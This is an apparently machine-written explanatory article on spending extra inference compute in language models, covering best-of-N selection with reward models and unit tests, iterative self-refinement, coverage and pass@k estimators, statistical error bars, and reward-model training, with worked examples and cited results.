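# Reward-model selection, unit-test selection and iterative self-refinement as ways to use extra inference compute

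## Three ways to spend more computation on one problem

Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a trained language model answers a question, to get a better answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes it a defining condition that the model's parameters stay frozen. Only the budget for that question grows, such as the number of samples or reasoning steps.

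Extra computation can help because a language model's output is partly random. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same question therefore usually give different answers, and one may be right where the other is wrong. A complete answer sampled this way is a *candidate*. One can sample many candidates and use a learned scoring network or a set of unit tests to choose which one to return, or have the model revise a single candidate in rounds. Much of the evidence comparing these methods comes from programming, where all of them apply to the same problems and a computer can run each answer to see what it does.

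### One problem, four candidates

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers, at least two of them different, and returns the second-largest distinct value. The problem statement gives one example, [3, 1, 2], for which the function should return 2. A model writes four programs. The scores in the table are illustrative, but the programs behave as shown.

| Candidate | What the program does | Reward-model score | Visible test: [3, 1, 2] → 2 | Generated test: [7, 7, 4] → 4 | Correct? |
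|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sorts the list, returns the last item but one | 0.84 | passes | fails (returns 7) | no |
| B | Removes duplicates, sorts, returns the last item but one | 0.79 | passes | passes | yes |
| C | Removes duplicates, sorts, returns the second item from the start | 0.41 | passes | fails (returns 7) | no |
| D | Returns the largest item | 0.07 | fails (returns 3) | fails (returns 7) | no |

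The *selector* is whatever chooses among the candidates. *Best-of-N* means sampling N candidates and returning the one the selector scores highest.

One common selector is a *reward model*, a trained network that takes the problem and one candidate and outputs a number meant to predict the candidate's quality or correctness. It does not run the program. In the table, it scores A 0.05 higher than B, so best-of-4 returns a wrong answer although a right one was available. The mistake is easy to make because A gives the correct result on every list except those in which the largest value occurs more than once.

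This kind of selection goes back to work on school mathematics problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from one network and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. Some labels were wrong, because a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning still counted as right. They then trained a second network, which they called a verifier, to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. Other terms have since appeared, and *V-STaR* (2024) treats "verifier" and "outcome-supervised reward model" as names for the same thing. Other reward models learn from people's rankings of answers, which suits tasks such as chat that have no single right answer.

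Programs allow a more direct check. A *unit test* is an input with its expected output, run against a program to see whether it behaves correctly. It matters a good deal who supplied the test:

- *Visible tests* come with the problem, like the [3, 1, 2] example above.
- *Generated tests* come from a model, often the same one that wrote the programs.
- *Hidden tests* stay with the evaluators, who use them to judge the final answer. A selector that consulted them would be looking at the answer key.

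The visible test eliminates D and leaves A, B and C tied, so a random pick among them is right one time in three. The generated test breaks the tie in favour of B, but nobody has checked that test. If the model had written 7 as the expected output for [7, 7, 4] (an easy mistake for a model that also wrote candidate A), A and C would have passed and B, the only correct program, would have failed.

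A and C are *false positives* on the visible test, meaning wrong candidates that the selector accepts as correct. Unit tests always leave room for these because they verify only the behaviours they test, as Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*. The term fits tests most naturally, since a test accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call this verification and distinguish it from ranking, which picks the best of several candidates. A reward model usually ranks, so the equivalent error is giving a wrong candidate the top score.

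Selection by tests became prominent with AlphaCode, a competitive programming system that Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. AlphaCode sampled up to millions of programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further inputs that a model had generated, and submitted at most ten. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, so comparing outputs could show that two programs differed but not which was right.

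In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had the model that wrote the programs also write complete tests, with expected outputs as well as inputs. They ran every program on every test and favoured large groups of programs that passed the same large set of tests. They had the model write the tests because people who use a coding assistant can't be expected to supply them for every function they want.

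A program can pass the hidden tests and still be wrong. Li and colleagues inspected by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises, and found that about 30% were wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) later extended HumanEval with many more tests and found a good deal of wrong code that the original tests had missed. In most published accuracy figures for code, "correct" means "passed the hidden tests", so the figures are only as reliable as those tests.

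### Revising one candidate

*Self-refinement* is a loop in which the model criticises or tests its own answer and rewrites it. Suppose the first draft is candidate D. The system runs it on the visible test, gets 3 where the test expects 2, and puts that result into the model's next prompt. The model finds that D returns the largest value and writes candidate A, which passes the visible test. If the rule is to stop once the visible test passes, the loop ends with a false positive. If the rule also has the model explain its program and compare the explanation with the problem statement, the comparison may reveal the error, because the statement includes the word "distinct", and the next draft may be candidate B. The model may instead judge A correct.

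*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is one of two papers from that year that set the standard forms of iterative self-refinement. It uses a single model, without further training, and three prompts: one to write the first answer, one to give feedback on it and one to rewrite it using the feedback. Each rewriting prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, and it returns the last draft.

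Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, worked only on code. They gave the model the results of running its program, sometimes along with its own explanation of what the program does. In one setting, each Python problem had three tests, but the model saw only one. A draft that passed the visible test could still be wrong, so the model had to judge for itself whether to stop. The loop above is in the same position when it reaches candidate A.

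Some revision now happens while the model is producing a single answer. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's early example o1-preview (September 2024), learn in training to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often correcting earlier steps as they go. A single candidate from such a model may already have been through several rounds of something like self-refinement. Best-of-N then chooses among answers the model has already revised, and an explicit refinement loop has to find errors that the model's own checking missed. Gains measured on 2023 models therefore may not carry over to reasoning models.

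### Producing a correct answer and recognising it

A simple pool of candidates makes it possible to put numbers on all this. Take a problem on which 30% of the model's candidates are correct, and sample the candidates independently. One candidate is wrong with probability 0.7, and all N are wrong with probability 0.7^N. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

1 − 0.7^N,

which comes to 30% for one candidate, 51% for two, 76% for four, 94% for eight and 99.7% for sixteen.

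*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. Papers on code generation call it pass@N or pass@k. If every problem in a benchmark were like this one, the formula above would give the expected coverage. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so coverage climbs more slowly as N grows, even with the same average success rate of 30%.

Coverage is a ceiling for any selector that returns one of the N candidates, and a high ceiling guarantees very little. Someone who picks at random from the pool is right 30% of the time at N = 1 and still 30% of the time at N = 1,000. The *selection gap* is coverage minus the accuracy of the candidates actually selected. For the random picker at N = 8 it is 64 percentage points. (*TIPCODER* (2026) measures the same gap under another name, as the distance between reward-model selection and an "oracle upper bound".)

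For parallel sampling, the accuracy of the returned answer is a product of two factors:

accuracy = coverage × P(selected candidate is correct, given that the pool contains a correct one).

Emadi calls the second factor conditional selection accuracy. If it is 80% at N = 8, the returned answer is right 75% of the time and the selection gap is 19 points. The first factor can only rise with N, but the second can rise or fall. A pool of eight contains on average 2.4 correct candidates and 5.6 wrong ones, and a pool of a hundred contains 30 and 70. The proportion is the same, but the larger pool has far more wrong candidates that might get the top score. Whether the returned answer's accuracy rises, levels off or falls depends on how both factors change.

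Selecting a correct answer is harder on difficult problems because fewer candidates are correct. If only 1% of candidates are correct, a hundred samples give a coverage of 63%, meaning a 63% chance that at least one is correct. A pool that does contain a correct answer typically has only one or two, among nearly a hundred wrong ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) therefore treat repeated sampling as two problems, coverage and precision, where precision is the ability to identify the correct samples.

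Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove that more sampling cannot, in general, solve the second problem along with the first. They construct a task with M possible answers, all of them right except one, where the selector has no information about which one is wrong. A random proposal is right with probability 1 − 1/M, which is close to 1 when M is large. But the proposals look the same whichever answer is wrong, so further samples don't help the selector identify it. That information has to come from another source, such as running the program or a trained judge.

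They also prove that if a judge comparing a right candidate with a wrong one prefers the right one with probability even slightly above one half, a majority vote over enough repeated comparisons makes the error as small as one likes. The proof requires each repetition to err independently, which is a demanding condition. A reward model that computes a fixed score for each candidate does not meet it, because it ranks the same two candidates the same way every time.

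An engineer can also use this split to decide what to fix. If the pool contains no correct candidate, the system needs more samples or a better generator. A better selector helps only when the current one passes over a correct candidate. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a correct fix among eight attempts for 79.0% of tasks and selected one for 76.4%. The selection gap was therefore 2.6 percentage points, and most failures came from generation.

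Recognising errors and producing better answers are harder to separate in self-refinement, because the model has to do both in every round. If it mistakes a wrong draft for a correct one, the loop ends too early. It may also mistake a correct draft for a wrong one and rewrite it, perhaps into a wrong answer. The correct version is then lost, since the basic loop returns only its last draft.

The drafts are also not independent samples, because the model writes each one with the previous one in its prompt, so the formula 1 − 0.7^N does not apply to them. An error message that pinpoints the bug may raise the second draft's chance of being correct well above 30%, while a first draft built on a mistaken idea may lower it. The coverage curve is therefore a standard of comparison for the loop, not a strict limit. Stroebl and colleagues note that the two approaches overlap in practice, because many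 systems both sample several answers and revise them.

On the example pool, a perfect selector would reach 76% accuracy with four candidates and 94% with eight. Each method can be judged by how fast it approaches that ceiling as computation grows, and whether it stays there. In early experiments on reward-model selection by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy improved up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall.

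## Measuring accuracy as the number of samples grows

Most of the evidence on best-of-N is presented as a plot of the share of problems solved against the number of candidates. A useful plot has two lines, one for coverage and one for the accuracy of the candidates the selector returns.

Brown and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, 250 times on each of the 300 real software issues in SWE-bench Lite. A single attempt solved 15.9% of the issues, and at least one of the 250 attempts solved 56%. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. But the 56% is coverage, which counts an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's hidden tests, and a developer with an open bug does not have those tests. The 15.9% may also be a little low. The team set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1.6 after a trial on 50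 issues, and the best temperature for many attempts may not be the best for one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models did best at 0.2 with a single sample and at 0.8 with a hundred.

On MATH, a set of hard word problems, coverage for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer from the samples: a majority vote over final answers, a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward scores. The largest improvement in accuracy with any of them over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three levelled off somewhere between about 100 and several hundred samples (the paper gives both figures).

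The experiment used only 128 problems, so 98.44% is 126 problems and 41.41% is 53. That gap of 73 problems is far too large to be due to chance. But the selectors' gain from a hundredfold increase in samples is about one problem, which is too small to distinguish from no gain in an experiment of this size.

### Coverage from one pool

The obvious way to measure coverage at N = 100 is to sample 100 candidates per problem and check whether any is right. That gives one yes or no per problem, and the next value of N needs a new batch. The standard method instead samples one larger pool of M candidates per problem, counts the c correct ones, and works out what share of all possible N-candidate subsets contains at least one of them:

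pass@N = 1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that N candidates drawn from the pool are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives the coverage estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced this estimate, using pools of 200 candidates and values of N up to 100.

The subset formula is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true coverage over many pools, although the estimate from any one pool may be wrong. Using c/M as the success rate and computing 1 − (1 − c/M)^N gives estimates that are too low on average. Take the earlier problem on which 30% of candidates are correct, with M = N = 2, so that the true coverage is 51%. The pool has no correct candidate with probability 49%, one with probability 42% and two with probability 9%. In those cases, the c/M calculation gives 0%, 75% and 100%, which averages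 40.5% when weighted by probability. The subset formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 51%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula needs independent samples and a pool reasonably large relative to N. *QuestA* (2025) uses pools at least twice as large as N.

The formula is undefined when N exceeds the pool size M, so any curve beyond that point is an extrapolation. A common method is to fit a straight line to coverage on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the fitted points come from the same samples and so aren't independent, that they have unequal variances, and that coverage may not follow a power law. They instead model how success rates vary between problems, and their predictions were closer than the straight-line fit to the coverage they measured with 10,000 samples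 per problem.

Their method assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it can't be used for self-refinement, where each attempt builds on the previous one. Plotting accuracy against the number of refinement rounds requires running the whole loop many times independently and recording accuracy after every round.

### Best-of-N accuracy from one pool

A similar count works for selected accuracy. Sort the pool by the selector's score, from lowest (i = 1) to highest (i = M). Candidate i wins in a subset when the subset contains it and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. Its weight is therefore

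C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

and the estimated accuracy is the total weight of the correct candidates. The derivation is in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering system that browses the web. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the same estimator in experiments that went up to N = 60,000.

The four programs from the earlier example form a small pool. Their reward-model scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.07 for D, 0.41 for C, 0.79 for B and 0.84 for A, and only B is correct.

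| N | Weight of D | Weight of C | Weight of B (correct) | Weight of A | Best-of-N accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

At N = 2 there are six possible pairs. B is selected from two of them, the pairs with C and with D, so its weight is 1/3. As N grows, more of the subsets include A, which is always selected over B, so accuracy falls to zero while coverage rises to 100%.

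Unit tests produce ties, so the accuracy calculation has to account for them. If L candidates score below a tied group and E score at or below it, the group's combined weight is [C(E, N) − C(L, N)] / C(M, N), which its members share equally. On the visible test, A, B and C tie above D, so accuracy is 25% at N = 1 and 33% at every larger N. On the generated test, only B passes, so accuracy equals coverage at every N. Depending on the selector, accuracy on the same four programs falls, levels off or rises as N grows.

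If the reward model had scored A at 0.78 instead of 0.84, B would rank first, and accuracy would be 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for N = 1 through 4. This small change in one score leaves the estimate at N = 1 unchanged but raises the estimate at N = 4 from 0% to 100%.

Larger pools have the same weakness. In a pool of M candidates, the top candidate has weight N/M. If M is 512, that is 1.6% at N = 8, half at N = 256 and everything at N = 512, where the estimate rests on one candidate per problem. At N = 256, the second candidate has about a quarter of the weight and the third about an eighth, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as an average of three candidates. When N is a tenth of the pool size, it is roughly as noisy as an average of 19. The estimate is therefore noisiest at large N, where a decline in accuracy would show up.

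Published error bars can leave out the uncertainty that comes from drawing only one pool of samples. Brown and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of each size from their 10,000 samples and plotted the spread. At N = 10,000 every subset is the entire pool, so the band has zero width where it should be widest. Stroebl and colleagues shuffled one pool of 200 samples 1,000 times, which averages out the effect of sample order but not the effect of which samples happened to be in the pool.

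In synthetic tests, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*) found that a valid 95% interval widened from 0.052 at N = 8 to 0.455 at N = 256. Their setting is harder than most because it reveals the true reward of only one answer per prompt. Someone who can grade the whole pool will get narrower intervals, but should still stop the curve well short of M and repeat the measurement with several fresh pools.

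### Standard errors and paired comparisons

Even a perfect estimate for each problem leaves the question of which problems the benchmark happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a larger population. With accuracy p on n problems and one graded answer per problem, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 50% and n = 500, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends 4.4 points either way. The changes in a curve that goes from 48% to 50% and back to 47% may therefore be noise. For the 128 MATH problems above, the standard error is 4.4 points.

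Two kinds of noise contribute. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise, which comes from the model answering differently each time, and data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. With K independent runs on each problem, the variance of the average is

(τ² + σ²/K) / n,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate across problems and σ² is the average run-to-run variance on one problem. Fresh pools shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

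How much this matters depends on the claim. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of tasks. Enough repeated runs can measure the first to any desired precision, but uncertainty from τ² remains in the second. It is therefore much easier to establish that accuracy falls after N = 64 on a given set of 500 software issues than on software issues in general.

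Much of the data noise cancels in a paired comparison, because a problem that is hard at N = 16 is usually hard at N = 64 too. Suppose accuracy on 500 problems rises from 50% to 54% between those two points. Treated as two separate exams, the results have a standard error of 3.2 points on the difference, and the 95% interval runs from −2 to +10. Now look at the individual problems. Say the selector gains 30 and loses 10, and the other 460 come out the same. The standard error of the average per-problem difference is then only 1.25 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5. The data are the same, but the gain is now clear. In general,

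variance of the difference = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b),

and the covariance is positive when the two settings tend to succeed on the same problems.

Pairing works well for comparing points on a best-of-N curve. If N doubles by adding new candidates to the old ones, the old winner keeps the top score half the time (ignoring ties), and on those problems the outcome cannot change. Comparisons between different models gain less from pairing alone. For HumanEval's 164 problems at 50% accuracy, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach 5% significance without pairing and by 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

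### Plateau, decline and fluctuation

An accuracy curve can stop rising in three ways:

- In a *plateau*, accuracy levels off, and further samples neither help nor hurt.
- In a *decline*, accuracy reaches a peak and then falls, and stays lower as N grows.
- In a *fluctuation*, accuracy moves up and down with no lasting direction.

Evaluators can distinguish a rise, a plateau and a decline by choosing a few values of N before looking at the curve, say 16, 64 and 256, and computing the paired change in accuracy between them with a confidence interval. Evidence of a decline requires an interval wholly below zero, and the decline should appear again in fresh pools of samples. For a plateau, the interval around zero must be narrow enough to exclude any gain or loss that would matter. A wide interval that includes zero is compatible with all three shapes, and calling it a plateau is probably the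 most common mistake here.

Fluctuation is the hardest pattern to interpret because noise alone can produce it. Fresh pools help here too, since dips that move to other values of N were noise. Dips that recur at the same N come from this combination of model, selector and benchmark, and may not appear on a different set of problems.

The smoothness of a measured accuracy curve is not reliable evidence of the true curve's shape. When all the points are computed from one pool, neighbouring points share almost all their candidates, so an unlucky pool can produce a smooth decline that isn't real. Sampling a new batch for each N gives a jagged line even if the true curve is smooth.

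Measuring a decline from the observed peak also tends to overstate it. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly there by luck, so later points will tend to be lower even if the true curve is flat. The simplest protection is to find the peak with one set of pools and measure the decline with another. Schweisthal and colleagues go further when they choose N. They compute lower confidence bounds on the paired gain over N = 1 that hold for all candidate values at once. They then pick the value with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

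In their own experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems and used an openly available reward model to select among them. For all three language models they tried, accuracy peaked and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the average reward score of the selected answer kept rising, so a plot of the reward score alone would not have shown the decline.

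### Judging the winner and counting the cost

The final answer should be scored by something the selector did not use. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the scores that picked a winner can overstate its expected reward. The WebGPT team selected answers with one reward model and estimated their quality with a second, trained on a separate part of the data. The second model predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, though the team expected it to overestimate quality at large N.

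For code, hidden tests determine whether a selected program counts as correct. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs using HumanEval's original tests, then checked them with a much larger set. They note that they would have missed the wrong programs they found if they had used the original tests for both steps.

The hidden tests also need checking. Brown and colleagues found 34 issues in SWE-bench Lite whose tests gave inconsistent results for the same fix, so they ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result. Without such a precaution, each of the 250 attempts at an issue is another chance for a wrong fix to pass by luck, which inflates coverage.

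Coverage should be reported alongside accuracy because accuracy can level off either when the remaining problems have no correct samples or when the selector fails to pick the correct ones. On HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues' best model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, out of 100, raised this to 44.5%. Coverage with those 100 samples was 77.5%, so a better selector could have raised accuracy much further.

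The number of samples, N, is a poor measure of cost. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, at least one of five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of issues, for a total of $10.80, while a single attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39. N also leaves out the cost of reward-model calls and test runs. Milletarì and Kundu recommend recording tokens, tool calls and retries alongside success rates. Elapsed time should be reported separately, because eight candidates can be generated in parallel, whereas eight rounds of revision must run one after another.

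## Selecting with a reward model

A reward model for best-of-N is usually a language model with one added layer that outputs a single number as a score. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added this layer to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model that writes code. The layer computes a program's score from the network's internal state at the last token of the finished program. Training adjusts the weights until better programs tend to score higher than worse ones.

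### Learning scores from pairs

The training data are pairs of answers to the same problem, with a label for which is better. Take a problem q with a better answer c⁺ and a worse answer c⁻, and write r(q, c) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings, sets

P(c⁺ beats c⁻) = σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a deficit of 2 gives 12%. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

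loss = −log σ(r(q, c⁺) − r(q, c⁻)).

The loss is 0.13 when the better answer scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore changes the weights mostly in response to pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score on one problem leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 7 has no fixed meaning across problems. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares candidates for the same problem, but it makes it harder to tell when a candidate is good enough to stop sampling. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* that unbounded scores make it hard to set one threshold for all questions.

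At answer time, best-of-N runs the reward model once per candidate. Each run is a single pass over existing text, which is much faster than writing the same amount of text token by token. Some verifiers instead write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares the two designs and finds single-pass scoring more practical under realistic computing budgets.

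Scoring candidates does not always require a separate network. Huang and colleagues trained language models so that the probability of answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" could be used as a score, which takes roughly ten extra tokens per candidate. They compared this with separate reward models of the same size, using best-of-16 on three datasets with two generators. The two methods were within two percentage points of each other in every comparison.

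### Preference, correctness and steps

People can label which of two programs is better, but they may easily miss an input on which one fails. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends judging correctness by running the code wherever possible, and reserving preference labels for secondary goals such as the quality of the reasoning.

Labels can also come from verified correctness, as in the early work on mathematics by Cobbe and colleagues. For code this requires tests, which Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write. It produced about 20 tests for each of 124,000 problems, but many were wrong, so a stronger model wrote one solution per problem and the team discarded every test that this solution failed. They then sampled 16 programs per problem from the model that was to become the reward model, and formed about 300,000 pairs according to the share of tests each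 program passed. Filtering the tests raised average best-of-16 accuracy from 45.2% to 47.7% on programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of an answer. Its training labels often come from completing a partial solution many times and counting how often the result is right. Best-of-N needs one number per candidate, so the step scores have to be combined. Huang and colleagues used the lowest step score, which makes sense if one bad step ruins a solution.

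Programs don't divide naturally into steps as mathematical solutions do, so *FunPRM* (2026) treats each function as a step. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) surveyed open-weight reward models for code as of September 2026 and found that most score only finished programs. None of the step-level models met all the survey's requirements, which included licensing. This gap is serious for methods that steer a program while the model is writing it, but matters less for best-of-N, which scores candidates only after they are all complete.

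### CodeScaler

*CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on programs produced as a by-product of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts that pass the tests become more likely in future. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way on 24,000 problems from DeepCoder, a dataset whose creators checked the tests against official solutions. The model wrote eight programs each time it attempted a problem. The team dropped the programs from the first 100 of the 250 training steps and formed 52,574 pairs from the rest. The programs varied widely in quality because the model was improving throughout.

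The team then fine-tuned an existing general-purpose reward model on the pairs. They also added pairs, about 30% of the data, in which the worse answer is a program written for a different problem. On a test set that included such mismatches, the extra pairs raised the chance that a good answer outscored a bad one from 91.1% to 99.0%. Much of that test consists of spotting irrelevant code, which is far easier than telling a correct program from a nearly correct one.

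CodeScaler labels a program good if it passes every test and bad if it fails any. Zeng and colleagues had used a looser rule. The better program in a pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the worse one by more than 40 percentage points, and the worse one had to pass at least one test.

The difference matters for programs like candidate A from the earlier example, which fails only when the largest value occurs more than once. Suppose A passes nine tests out of ten and the correct program B passes all ten. B and A form a training pair under the strict rule but not under the looser one, because B's lead is too small. Under the looser rule, no program that passes 60% or more of the tests can be the worse program in a pair, so the reward model isn't trained to reject nearly correct programs.

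In practice the effect was small. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version that counted any program with a pass rate above 70% as good. Averaged over four benchmarks, best-of-8 accuracy was 42.88% with strict labels and 42.41% with the looser ones. The largest difference on any benchmark was about two problems out of 239. But the comparison used carefully checked tests. When a model writes the tests, as in Zeng and colleagues' data, a correct program may fail a faulty test, so tolerating some failures could help.

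Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler, given one correct and one incorrect program, scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Within groups of eight programs, the top-scoring one was correct 79.8% of the time. Both figures are probably higher than they would be on unfamiliar problems, because the programs were written during the same kind of training run that supplied the pairs. The second figure also depends on how many programs in each group were correct. If 70% were, a random pick would be right 70% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues don't give a random-pick baseline alongside the figure.

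In 347 groups, the top-scoring program was wrong even though the group contained a correct one. These programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring programs, and their written reasoning was 38% longer. In one case, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong one of 661 characters, which solved the mirror image of the problem, scored 7.53. This suggests that the model partly rewards length. However, the percentages compare different groups, and harder problems tend to have both longer programs and more wrong ones, so difficulty may account for some of the pattern.

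### Why pairwise accuracy does not determine best-of-N accuracy

A correct program in a pool with seven wrong ones has to outscore all seven to be selected. If it won each comparison independently with probability 87.9%, it would win all seven only 41% of the time. The real figure is higher because the comparisons all involve the same correct program and so are not independent, but pairwise accuracy is not enough to calculate how much higher. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports best-of-N accuracy separately because a single ranking error is enough to make the selection wrong.

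With two candidates, pairwise accuracy does settle the matter. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that if a share p of candidates is correct and A is the pairwise accuracy on that problem, then

accuracy at N = 2 is p² + 2p(1 − p)A.

Both candidates are correct with probability p², in which case either choice is correct. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and the selector then picks it with probability A.

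When N is greater than 2, reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can select correct answers at very different rates. For example, on the problem where 30% of candidates are correct, imaginary model X scores 12% of the wrong answers above every correct one and the rest below every correct one. Imaginary model Y scores 12% of the correct answers below every wrong one and the rest above every wrong one. Both models have a pairwise accuracy of 88%.

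| N | Best-of-N accuracy, model X | Best-of-N accuracy, model Y | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 51% |
| 4 | 56% | 71% | 76% |
| 8 | 47% | 91% | 94% |
| 16 | 25% | 99% | 99.7% |

Model Y's mistakes are nearly harmless because a larger pool almost always contains another correct answer with a high score. Model X ranks some wrong answers at the top, and one such answer in the pool is enough to make the selected answer wrong. Only 8.4% of all candidates are overrated in this way, but a pool of 16 contains at least one about 75% of the time.

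Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at large N depends only on the top end of the score range. Let s be the rate at which correct answers exceed a very high score, divided by the rate at which wrong answers exceed it. As that score rises towards the maximum and s settles to a fixed value, best-of-N accuracy approaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p).

With p = 30%, a ratio of 10 gives a limit of 81%, and reaching 95% takes a ratio of about 44. Early results reveal little about s, so they are a poor guide to later ones. Dorner and colleagues found that, on one school mathematics question, accuracy was almost identical with different verifiers up to N = 3 and then diverged.

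*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N. For imperfect models, benchmark scores are useful but imperfect predictors of performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' average scores on its benchmark and their average best-of-N results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), accuracy on single pairs correlated at only about 0.6 with the quality of the resulting system, and comparing more answers per prompt improved the prediction.

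Even when benchmark scores correlate well with best-of-N accuracy, two reward models can rank in the opposite order on the two measures. The 4-billion-parameter version of CodeScaler scored 82.9 on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, against 81.5 for the 8-billion-parameter general-purpose model it was compared with. In best-of-8 selection it did worse, with 39.8% against 41.2%. The direct way to choose a reward model is to measure best-of-N accuracy with the intended generator and the intended N.

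### What each doubling of N gains

*TIPCODER* includes an experiment of this kind that controls for inference compute. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B generated the programs, and AceCodeRM-32B, the larger of Zeng and colleagues' two reward models, selected among them. The benchmarks were HumanEval+ (HumanEval with the extended tests), MBPP+ (a similar set of exercises) and BigCodeBench (more realistic tasks that call software libraries). The token counts include the problem, all N programs and everything the reward model reads.

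| N | MBPP+ accuracy | Gain from doubling (points) | MBPP+ tokens per problem | MBPP+ time (s) | HumanEval+ accuracy | BigCodeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.46% | – | 250 | 0.22 | 78.86% | 41.64% |
| 2 | 70.37% | 5.91 | 712 | 0.47 | 85.77% | 36.32% |
| 4 | 73.07% | 2.70 | 1,294 | 0.72 | 83.54% | 42.54% |
| 8 | 73.54% | 0.47 | 2,468 | 1.20 | 84.15% | 44.56% |
| 16 | 74.60% | 1.06 | 4,814 | 2.11 | 84.15% | 46.05% |

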